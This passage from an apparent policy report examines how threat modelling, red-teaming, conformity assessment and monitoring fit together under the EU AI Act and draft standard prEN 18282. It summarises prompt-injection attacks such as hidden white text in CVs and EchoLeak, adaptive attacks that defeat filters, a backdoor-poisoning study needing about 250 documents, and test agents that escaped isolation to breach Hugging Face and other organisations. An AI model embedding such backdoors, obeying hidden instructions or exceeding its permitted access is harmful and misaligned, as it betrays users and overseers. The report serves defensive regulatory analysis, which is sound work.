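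Repeating a test can change the result too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends running a test several times, because an attack success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible. It adds that the attacks must suit the application, since a banking chatbot's score on questions unrelated to banking may be misleading. The grading can also be wrong. Testers often use a second AI model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues found such graders unreliable enough that they checked all their attacks by hand.

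So if the CV ranker's provider reports that 12 per cent of attacks succeeded, an assessor can conclude very little without knowing which attacks the testers tried, how many times they tried each one, what they knew about the defences and who judged the results.

### Weaknesses from training

More effort won't necessarily help if the weakness is a backdoor, a hidden response that a trigger sets off. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much training data an attacker must tamper with to create a backdoor. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

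The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models and trained each combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. This failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the total.

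Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models may be easier to poison, because their developers collect text from more places.

A red team that receives the finished model has little chance of noticing the poisoning, because it doesn't know the trigger. Even a close guess may not help. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues gave poisoned models phrases resembling the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. Models they poisoned at a later stage of training also scored about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data.

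Inspecting the data before training would catch some poisoning, but not all. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned an attacker's chosen responses even though those responses never appeared in the training data. They suggest defences at several stages, such as filtering the data before training and searching the trained model for backdoors. The CV ranker's provider may be unable to filter the data, because another company trained the language model. It would then have to rely on that company's account of where the data came from and how it was checked.

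The study shows that a model can pass ordinary tests even though someone has tampered with it, which is enough to make records from the training stage worth having. It doesn't show that products on the market contain backdoors. The backdoors in the study were simple, and the team did not test whether those from the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Earlier research on this is inconclusive, and in the team's experiments further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

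### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment covers one version of the system at one date, and much of what the assessor reads comes from the provider. The evidence on what such an assessment misses is indirect, because the studies above tested models and defences rather than assessors' work.

Suppose the CV ranker's provider had used one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and had put the near-zero attack success rate reported by its developers in the technical documents. An assessor could have confirmed that the test took place, that the provider recorded it properly and that the result met the target, and still approved a system that an adaptive attacker could break nine times out of ten. To avoid this, the assessor would have to ask how the testers chose their attacks, which requires some knowledge of red-teaming.

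The date of an assessment matters because both the system and the attacks change. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red-team tests in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, and warn that a repair can create a new risk. An assessment after the first round would not have covered the later repairs. The next section covers the legal rules for some of these changes.

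Assessments also cover one product at a time, so they can miss weaknesses that several products share. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly on models from the same developer. If a CV ranker, a credit scorer and an exam marker all use the same language model, three assessors might each accept a small risk without realising that one attack could work on all three products. Information about a weakness also doesn't always reach other companies. Sinha and colleagues mention a flaw that let outsiders extract training data from a model. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

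Still, an assessor can insist that the provider deal with a red team's findings, which the red team itself can't do. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the problems, decides which are most urgent and checks the repairs. Conformity assessment is well suited to checking procedures like these.

### Monitoring

Monitoring is the only one of the four activities that deals with real attackers, who often behave differently from the ones in research papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of web pages that had got past an AI system for detecting phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. In 100 pages that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Most academic work at the time studied much more mathematical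 attacks. A threat modeller who had read only that work would have prepared for the wrong attacker, and correcting the mistake required data from a system in use.

The system is already exposed to attack when monitoring begins. If staff monitoring the X-ray reader discover in June that someone has been altering images since March, they can stop the attack, but some patients will have gone three months without a diagnosis.

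Monitoring staff can also see only what the system records. If a CV ranker stores only the final scores, they can't tell later whether a candidate came first because of experience or because of a line of white text in the CV. In the contest that He and Zharmagambetov describe, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. An organisation that relied on users to report strange answers would have missed all 8,648 successful attacks. A log of the agent's actions might have revealed them, but only if someone had decided to keep one. Majumdar and colleagues therefore argue that designers should build monitoring into a system from the start.

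Some attacks leave no trace in a system's logs. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention researchers who could reconstruct the encrypted answers of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing network traffic. An attacker who only observes traffic sends nothing to the system, so its logs would look normal. The logs also wouldn't show a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

Automatic alarms don't fully solve the problem. Four of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were filters that flag suspicious text. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a stricter filter would also have flagged more innocent ones. Monitoring software that relies on similar filters would have similar trouble. However, a filter judges each message as it arrives, while monitoring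 staff can also look back over a month of records and notice that 40 applicants used the same odd sentence.

### Do real incidents cross stages?

The studies so far are mostly experiments and contests. If real attacks usually stayed within one stage of the lifecycle, a provider could manage with a separate evaluation of each stage. Two recent incidents suggest that attacks don't always stay within one stage.

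In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own documents and messages. Smith and Ingram mention it as a case where an attacker could have extracted data through the documents that guide Copilot's answers. The weakness came from the design decision to let a language model read material that outsiders can influence while it has access to private information, but the attack would have come during operation. Someone who tested the language model without the documents would have had little chance of finding this route.

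Microsoft already knew about this general kind of attack. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues explained their threat model with almost the same example, in which an assistant summarises a user's emails and a scammer sends one containing hidden instructions. Microsoft was not necessarily careless, since it may have tested for the attack and missed this version. But the case shows that a company can list an attack and still be vulnerable to it.

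In the other incident, the security failure occurred during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the public repository of models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

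These tests measured hacking ability, not the security of an AI system, but they show that testing can itself create security problems. People usually think of testing as the stage that finds problems, and leave it out when they list the stages where problems can start. A test environment has network connections, passwords and sometimes real data, so it belongs in the threat model and needs monitoring. In OpenAI's case, the organisation under attack made the incident public before the testers had worked out that their own agents were probably responsible. A hospital that tests an X-ray reader on its own network, with real patients' images, would take a smaller risk of the same general kind.

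The two incidents show that decisions at one stage can cause harm at another, even in large companies with experienced security teams. A smaller provider of CV software is unlikely to be better protected. But neither Copilot nor the agents were high-risk systems that had passed a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so the incidents can't show that such an assessment would have missed these problems, or that a joined evaluation would have caught them. Two cases chosen because they cross stages also can't show how often this happens.

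## What does EU law already join together?

The AI Act joins only some of these activities. The provider of a high-risk system must identify its risks, test it, document the results, complete a conformity assessment and monitor the system in use. At several points, the provider must also use the results of one step in another. Red-teaming is the main exception, because the Act does not require it by name for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial edition of the Act, contains the articles as amended in July 2026.

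### When the duties begin

The main duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Schnitzer and colleagues still give the original dates of 2 August 2026 for systems listed by use and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to the CV ranker and the August 2028 date to the X-ray reader. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

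Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. A provider that launches a CV ranker in November 2027 and keeps the same design could keep selling it without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives providers a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make the system more secure.

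### From risk management to monitoring and back

| Part of the Act | Activity it requires | Where the result must go |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risk analysis, similar to threat modelling, and testing | Into the system's design and safeguards |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | None by name, but tests must confirm that the system complies | Into the instructions for deployers |
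| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures for testing, risk management and monitoring | Nowhere in particular |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | A record of the risk analysis, the tests and the monitoring plan | To the assessor and, on request, the authorities |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Conformity assessment | Into the provider's declaration that the system complies |
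| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Continuous monitoring | Back into risk management |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Reporting, as part of monitoring | To the authorities |

Risk management under Article 9 is a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. This is close to threat modelling, but it starts from harm to people and does not require a list of attackers or their routes. Article 9 probably covers an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, since foreseeable misuse includes foreseeable human behaviour. It may not cover a competitor who copies the ranker's model through an extraction attack, because the copying may hurt only the provider. A provider that relies only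 on its Article 9 analysis could therefore overlook attacks on confidentiality, which Article 15 lists among those that a system may need to resist.

Article 9 also links testing to risk management. The provider must test the system to choose the right safeguards. This testing must happen before sale at the latest, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include resilience against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. Some form of security testing therefore seems unavoidable, but the provider chooses the attacks and the threshold. The CV ranker's provider could set a maximum attack success rate of 5 per cent and meet it with a fixed list of old attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

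Article 15 covers operation as well as development, since its measures against AI-specific attacks include detecting and responding to them. According to Pötsch, Nolte and colleagues doubt whether organisational measures are compulsory. The article's wording helps to explain this doubt, because the paragraph on robustness calls for "technical and organisational measures", while the one on cybersecurity mentions only technical solutions. In practice, Article 17 narrows the gap by requiring written procedures for managing data and a record of which managers and staff are responsible for what.

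Article 17 is the closest the Act comes to a single framework. It puts risk management, testing, monitoring, incident reporting and the handling of changes into one quality management system, and the provider must specify how often it will repeat its tests. This partly answers the worry that nobody is responsible for weaknesses between the activities. But a company can keep all its procedures in one manual without the people who follow them reading each other's results. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the duty to set up a risk management system has direct equivalents in general standards such as ISO 31000 and does not address any risk specific to AI.

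The technical documentation connects the evidence more directly. Under Annex IV, it describes the risk management system and the cybersecurity measures, and includes signed test reports and the post-market monitoring plan. The provider therefore has to plan its monitoring before the assessment. The European Parliament and Council have told the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems must comply.

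The Act also requires design decisions that determine some of what monitoring staff can see later. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events that help to reveal risks, support monitoring or show that the system has changed substantially. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The CV ranker's provider therefore decides which events are relevant, and might not record the text that the model received. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for an attack that nobody notices for a year.

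The strongest link runs from monitoring back to risk management. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. The provider must then use the monitoring data to look for risks that the first analysis missed. One clause of Article 9 requires measures only against the risks in the original analysis, but a later paragraph also requires the provider to reduce risks found through monitoring. Article 20 also requires providers to immediately correct a system they have reason to think no longer complies.

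Serious-incident reports are a weaker source of security information because the definition depends on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. If altered pixels make the X-ray reader miss a tumour and the patient suffers serious harm, that counts as a serious incident, but a failed attack doesn't, and model theft usually won't either. An applicant who cheats the CV ranker may make the shortlist unfair without anyone breaking fundamental-rights law. The authorities will therefore hear about few of the near misses that would help other providers prepare.

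Reports normally go to national authorities. Since the amendment, they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group of companies makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. There are exceptions, including AI in regulated products. If a language-model developer sold its own CV ranker, for example, the AI Office would supervise both the ranker and the model. When unrelated companies make the system and the model, no single authority supervises both by default.

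### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of the CV ranker assesses its own system without an outside body, as do the providers of most systems that are high-risk because of their use. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

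Biometric systems, including those for remote identification and emotion recognition, follow a different rule. Their providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the European standards that create a presumption of compliance. Otherwise they need a notified body. For biometric systems that the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

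AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. For the X-ray reader, the notified body, which is the outside organisation that assesses it as a medical device, also checks its cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act and the provider's quality management. The provider prepares one set of documents and one declaration of conformity for both laws. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, for example because it distrusts a low attack success rate, it can require more tests or carry out its own under Annex VII of the AI Act.

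The rules differ between regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when they add high-risk AI, as long as the standards or equivalent official specifications also cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's duties can be limited. Machinery is now covered almost entirely by its own law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

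Self-assessment can make evidence easier to link because a single company holds the threat model, the test results and the monitoring data. But nobody independent has to check whether the company used them. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, class a provider's own conformity assessment and monitoring as internal auditing. They want researchers, journalists and civil-society groups to have access to the data and models of high-risk systems. Their main concern is harm to society, such as discrimination, but outside researchers find security flaws too. Wide access to a model's internals could also help attackers, so it would make sense to limit access for security testing to vetted researchers.

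Outside assessment would also help with weaknesses that several products share. Notified bodies that assess the same types of AI system must tell each other about problems that led to negative assessment results. The makers of a CV ranker, a credit scorer and an exam marker have no such duty when they assess their own products, even if all three use the same language model. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

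### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. Suppose the CV ranker's provider replaces the language model. If the original assessment did not foresee this and the new model affects compliance, the provider has to repeat the assessment. If the provider assesses the system itself, it also decides whether the change is substantial, although an authority may later disagree.

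The provider can avoid some repeat assessments by declaring changes in advance. Under the Act, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. For example, the provider could declare that the CV ranker will learn from new applications every month, with limits on how far its results may shift and a set of attacks that it must resist each time. The assessment would then cover a planned range of versions instead of one. The provider could also plan for security updates, because the definition of a substantial modification does not clearly exempt them. Without a plan, it might be unclear whether a quick repair to the program that reads PDFs requires a new assessment.

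This rule covers changes in the system but not changes in the attackers. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in a CV, an unchanged ranker becomes less secure. The provider still has to address the new risk through monitoring and correction, but it doesn't have to repeat the conformity assessment. Certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for regulated products and four for systems listed by use, so those systems are eventually reassessed. Self-assessed systems have no certificate, so no expiry date prompts a reassessment.

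A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This might happen to an employer that replaces the ranker's language model with a cheaper one. The original provider must then supply technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

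### Red-teaming and the supplier of the model

Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires "adversarial testing", but only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model may belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Articles 9, 15 and 17, which apply to high-risk systems, do not use the term. The developer of the language model inside a CV ranker may therefore have to test the model by attacking it, but the ranker's provider has no explicit duty to test the ranker this way.

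The developer's tests are a poor substitute. They assess dangers to society at large, whereas the ranker's provider needs to know whether white text in a PDF can change a shortlist. They also do not cover the PDF program, the applicants' page or the database.

The Act arguably requires red-teaming of high-risk systems indirectly. Providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and it is hard to show that a system that reads strangers' documents is resilient without trying to attack it. This reading is sensible for systems built on language models. But a provider could reply that legislators used the words "adversarial testing" in one part of the Act and left them out of another. An authority that rejected this reply would still have to decide how many attacks the testers should try and how skilled the testers should be.

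The ranker's provider also depends on information from the model's supplier. Article 25 requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The article now mentions AI models expressly, and the amendment added fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers are exempt if they make tools or components, other than general-purpose models, publicly available under an open-source licence.

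The provider can therefore demand an agreement, but the law does not specify its exact contents. It does not expressly entitle the provider to the supplier's training data, its red-team reports or a warning before the model changes. A small software company may have little power to negotiate for these with a large developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. Useful terms would cover the origin of the training data, the results of attack tests, access for the provider's own testers and notice of every update. Without notice, the provider might not know that its system had changed, and so could not assess whether the change was substantial.

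### Credit for compliance with other laws

A provider does not always have to prove a high-risk system's cybersecurity separately under the AI Act. Article 42 of that Act, as amended, repeats a rule from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This holds only as far as the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements.

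The CV ranker's provider would have to show how the system resists poisoned data and hidden instructions, because a declaration covering only passwords, software updates and the repair of known flaws would not be enough. The rule leaves the provider's other duties in place, including those on accuracy, robustness and risk management. It does not apply to the X-ray reader, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

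A certificate or statement of conformity under a Cybersecurity Act scheme has a similar effect if the scheme's reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. Again, this applies only as far as the certificate or statement covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A certificate for the database would support a claim about the database but not about the language model.

These rules save providers from repeating work, but they carry over an assessment's conclusion, which is less useful than the evidence behind it. The provider also needs the full test report to update the threat model or plan the monitoring.

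### The degree of integration

The Act partly links the evidence from risk analysis, documentation, assessment and monitoring. The provider must record the results of its risk analysis and tests for the assessment, and must feed data from operation back into the risk analysis. Red-teaming is part of this process only if the provider chooses it as a form of testing. Even then, no rule requires the provider to base the attacks on its risk analysis or give the findings to its monitoring staff. The Act also does not provide a full shared vocabulary for security work, since it defines conformity assessment and post-market monitoring but not threat modelling or red-teaming.

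It is also not a single scheme for security. The conformity assessment ends in one declaration, but the declaration covers everything from data quality to human oversight and gives no security grade. A buyer can't tell from it whether a compliant system's security is very good or only just adequate. The instructions for use are more informative, because they must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it.

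The United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance for the security of AI. In January 2025 its government published a code of practice that covers threat modelling, security testing, monitoring and the safe disposal of data and models. The code is more explicit than the AI Act about some of the activities that an evaluation should join, and the Act has no comparable rule on retiring a system. But no assessor has to check whether companies follow the code. A firm that sells a new CV ranker only in Britain could ignore it. From December 2027, the firm would have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the same product to an employer in France.

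## How far do the European harmonised standards go?

The AI Act requires the CV ranker's provider to test its defences, but does not specify which attacks to try or which events should trigger a retest. The EU leaves such details to technical standards. The most important one for security is prEN 18282, which is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. It goes further than the Act in connecting threat analysis with attack tests, but it covers only AI-specific security.

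### How a standard creates a presumption of compliance

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, European organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft goes through a public enquiry, in which people in the member countries can comment, and then normally through a Formal Vote on the final text. Once published, the standard gains special status under the AI Act only when the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

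From then on, according to the European Commission's request, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, as far as the standard covers them. If a regulator questions the CV ranker's security, a provider that followed the standard can point to it, and the regulator would have to show that the ranker falls short anyway. A provider that didn't follow the standard may still comply with the Act, but it has to defend its own reading of the law.

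A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Annex ZA of prEN 18282 sets out which of the Act's requirements the standard aims to cover. The draft is meant to support Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, so a provider that followed every clause would gain no presumption of conformity with the requirements on human oversight or training data quality.

A weak standard can therefore do more harm than weak advice. If a standard accepted tests with a fixed list of old attacks, a provider could meet it with a system that a persistent attacker could easily break, and the regulator would have to start by assuming that the system complied.

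### What the draft asks a provider to do

JTC 21 sent prEN 18282 out for enquiry in May 2026, and DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 15 July. The standards bodies sell the full text, which costs at least 149.80 euros at DIN. The free sample contains the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but only the titles of clauses 4 to 12, where the requirements are. The titles show which subjects a provider has to deal with and in what order, but not how strict the requirements are.

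Clause 5 sets up a "cybersecurity framework" for the system, including the outcomes it must achieve. The next seven clauses give the details. The right-hand column below applies their titles to the CV ranker.

| Clause | Subject | What the CV ranker's provider might write or do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances and assets | Strangers upload the CVs; the ranking and the applicants' data need protection |
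| 7 | Vulnerabilities | The language model may obey instructions in a CV |
| 8 | Threats | An applicant hides an instruction in white text |
| 9 | Risks | The attack is cheap and could make a shortlist unfair |
| 10 | Measures | The PDF program discards text that a human reader could not see |
| 11 | Verification and testing | Testers submit CVs with hidden text, and do so again after an update |
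| 12 | Documentation | The technical file records the threat, the measure and the test result |

Clause 6 requires the provider to examine how people will use the system before looking for weaknesses. CEN-CENELEC defines "circumstances" as short-term conditions that shape a risk, and "environment" as the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors. The employer's network would be part of the ranker's environment. A week in which recruiters receive too many applications to check the ranking would be a circumstance, and would make an attack easier. Annex D of the draft lists AI-specific assets and is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The list should help threat modellers avoid overlooking assets that need protection.

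Clauses 7 and 8 treat weaknesses in the system separately from the threats that exploit them. Each has a subclause that links its findings to the other's and to the measures, so a provider that finds a threat with no matching measure would know it has more work to do.

Clause 9, on risks, has to reconcile two definitions of risk. The one taken from the AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk, adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, covers loss or disruption from an incident, and a note extends it to harm to an organisation. The second definition therefore covers a competitor copying the ranker's model, which Article 9 of the AI Act may not. The draft lists this kind of theft, model extraction, among attacks on confidentiality. Such risks still have to be fitted into the provider's general risk analysis, and subclause 9.3, judging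 by its title, is meant to link the two.

The definition of an incident is also broader than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It includes events that could have compromised the system but did not, so a failed attack on the X-ray reader could count. The definition does not oblige the hospital to report the attack to anyone, but a provider that collected such near misses would have better material for its next threat model than the official reports.

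### Five kinds of measure

Clause 10, the longest, covers data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It includes five kinds of measure for each: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

Suppose the CV ranker learns from recruiters' past decisions, and someone with access to the records changes them to favour graduates of one university. The provider could *prevent* this by limiting who can edit the records, and *detect* it by looking for sudden shifts in the data. It could *respond* by stopping the next round of training, and *resolve* the problem by removing the false records and retraining the model. A limit on how much one month's data can change the scores would be a *control*, which in the draft means a measure that contains an attack's consequences over time.

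This structure brings some monitoring into the security evaluation. Under the draft's definition, detection can rely on monitoring and take place during training, deployment or operation. A provider working through clause 10 therefore has to consider before release what its staff will need to see afterwards.

The draft spends about eleven pages on measures against the five groups of attacks, but only about a page on generative models, including large language models. The subclause on generative models has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. The drafters may have thought that the rest of clause 10 already applies to language models, and the draft does define both direct and indirect prompt injection. But public contests have produced the clearest evidence of failing defences in language models, and a provider of a CV ranker would probably want more than a page about them.

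### From threats to tests

The titles in clause 11 closely follow the attacks in clause 10. They cover testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, and exploiting the model or algorithm, so a provider that has identified a threat can find the corresponding kind of test. The link is closest in adversarial testing, where the provider must first identify the "relevant" attacks. If "relevant" refers to the threats found under clause 8, the natural reading, the red team would start from the threat model, which the AI Act does not require.

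Three other titles in clause 11 address problems that red-teaming research has exposed. One subclause deals with assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can change a result a great deal, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences showed. An assessor who knows which assumption the testers made can interpret their result.

Another subclause is about "life cycle triggers", presumably events that require new tests. Obvious examples would be replacing the ranker's language model and the publication of a new attack, but the subclause's title alone doesn't show whether changes outside the system count. If they do, the standard would fill a gap in the AI Act, which does not require a new conformity assessment when attackers improve and the system stays the same.

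The draft also names red-team testing, which the Act does not mention for high-risk systems. Once the Commission has cited the standard, red-teaming could become a normal part of showing compliance with Article 15, even though following the standard would remain voluntary. The effect depends on whether the standard requires providers to red-team every high-risk system, which would be a large step, or only lets them consider it, which would add very little.

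According to its scope, the draft gives objective criteria for judging whether a measure is good enough. But the subclause on acceptance criteria is short, and starts on the same page as four other headings, including the one on red-team testing. It could contain a rule on how providers should set their own pass marks, but it is probably too short to set separate marks for systems that rank CVs and systems that read X-rays, and nobody has yet agreed on such marks.

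Clause 12 then requires a record of the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and of the instructions for use. With all this in one file, an assessor could start from hidden text in a CV, find the measure against it and check whether the testers tried to get past it. This is linked evidence, at least up to release. None of the titles mentions what a provider should do with the threat model when a red team finds an attack missing from it, or when monitoring staff discover one in use. An annex has a heading on how threats evolve, but that annex only gives guidance.

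### The draft's own limits

The introduction to prEN 18282 limits the standard to AI-specific security. It excludes ordinary security, such as the protection of passwords, networks and databases, but notes that an AI system depends on it. Other standards would therefore have to cover the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found, or a CV database that still has its default password.

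Dividing the work this way makes sense for standards writers, because good standards for ordinary IT security already exist and AI specialists have no reason to rewrite them. But it is awkward for evaluation, because attackers can combine the two kinds of weakness. Someone might break into the employer's network through an old flaw in the PDF program and then alter the ranker's training data. The draft covers the data poisoning, but the break-in falls under another document. Unless the provider puts the two analyses together, the team behind each could assume that the other has dealt with the route from the break-in to the training data.

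It also leaves part of Article 15 without a presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre reads the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement as applying to the whole system, and a standard on AI-specific security can't cover all of that. The Cyber Resilience Act may fill the gap for the CV ranker, but not for the X-ray reader. That law's standards are also late. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

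The draft supplies methods whose results the provider can use in its general risk management under the AI Act, rather than setting up a separate risk management system. This is sensible, because a second system could produce a second list of risks and a second decision about which to accept. However, the security work then depends on another standard for its final step.

A provider may also replace a measure with one of its own when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Some flexibility of this kind is necessary because nobody can reliably train a language model to ignore hidden instructions. A rule that demanded it would ban the CV ranker or encourage its provider to exaggerate. The exception should allow alternatives such as the PDF program that removes invisible text. However, the provider of the CV ranker assesses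 its own system, so it also decides whether its justification is good enough, whereas a notified body would at least read the justification for the X-ray reader.

The standard's scope includes organisational measures, but its annex of recommended organisational controls is not binding. It therefore remains unclear whether Article 15 makes such measures compulsory. Unless clause 10 requires them, rules on who may change the training data could be good practice under the standard but not necessary for compliance with it.

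### The companion standards

Only one of the draft's several companions, EN 18286, has legal effect so far. It specifies the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect under the Act on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox confirms the decision in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) and calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act.

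Smith (2025) explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, not how well the product works. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard also addresses cybersecurity and risk management. But the presumption that Arthur Cox describes applies only to Article 17, so a certificate of good procedure would not show that a product meets Article 15. A provider could follow EN 18286 faithfully, with a procedure for security testing, a person in charge of it and a date for the next test, and still sell a ranker that can be manipulated with white text.

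Two other drafts cover work that the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, relies on. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026, the same month as prEN 18282. The general risk analysis belongs under prEN 18228 and should include the security findings. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging and is the first part of a planned "trustworthiness framework". If the final version does not require the CV ranker's provider to keep the text its model received, a detection measure under prEN 18282 may have nothing to examine.

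The committee is also working on prEN 18285, which covers conformity assessment, and plans a report, numbered 18347, on how the standards fit together. The seeming need for this report suggests that the fit is not obvious to the people who will have to use the standards.

### One framework in several volumes?

The standards bodies present the standards as a single set. Estonia's standards organisation, EVS, writes that they should form a "consistent and comprehensive framework" for high-risk AI. This is partly true, because one committee writes most of them at the Commission's request, they share definitions from the AI Act, and the drafters of prEN 18282 intend people to use it with the others. In theory, a provider could use the whole set to deal with an attack that hides text in a CV. It would test for the attack under the cybersecurity standard, decide under the risk standard whether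 the remaining danger is acceptable, keep the necessary logs under the logging standard and schedule the next test under the quality standard.

But a provider does not have to use the set this way. The cybersecurity draft has no normative references, so a provider can comply with it without applying any other standard. Its guidance on other standards is in non-binding annexes. The presumption of conformity also works requirement by requirement, so a provider can rely on EN 18286 and ignore the rest. Even a provider that uses the full set won't have an evaluation of the whole system's security, because ordinary IT security is covered elsewhere.

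So the standards are closer to linked evidence than to a single scheme, and the links are stronger within prEN 18282 than between it and the other standards. That may be enough. Keeping the standards separate lets JTC 21 revise the clause on adversarial testing without reopening the rules on quality management, which is one of the better arguments against a single scheme. The most useful improvement would be a modest binding rule specifying which results must be carried over from each standard's assessment to the others. For example, a failed red-team test would have to appear in the general risk analysis.

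### Delays and the skipped vote

The standards are late. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue, prEN 18282 was due to reach the enquiry stage by 27 August 2025 but reached it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. In May 2026, *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (Mondaq, 2026) reported that the complete set of standards was not expected before late 2026, and gave this as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

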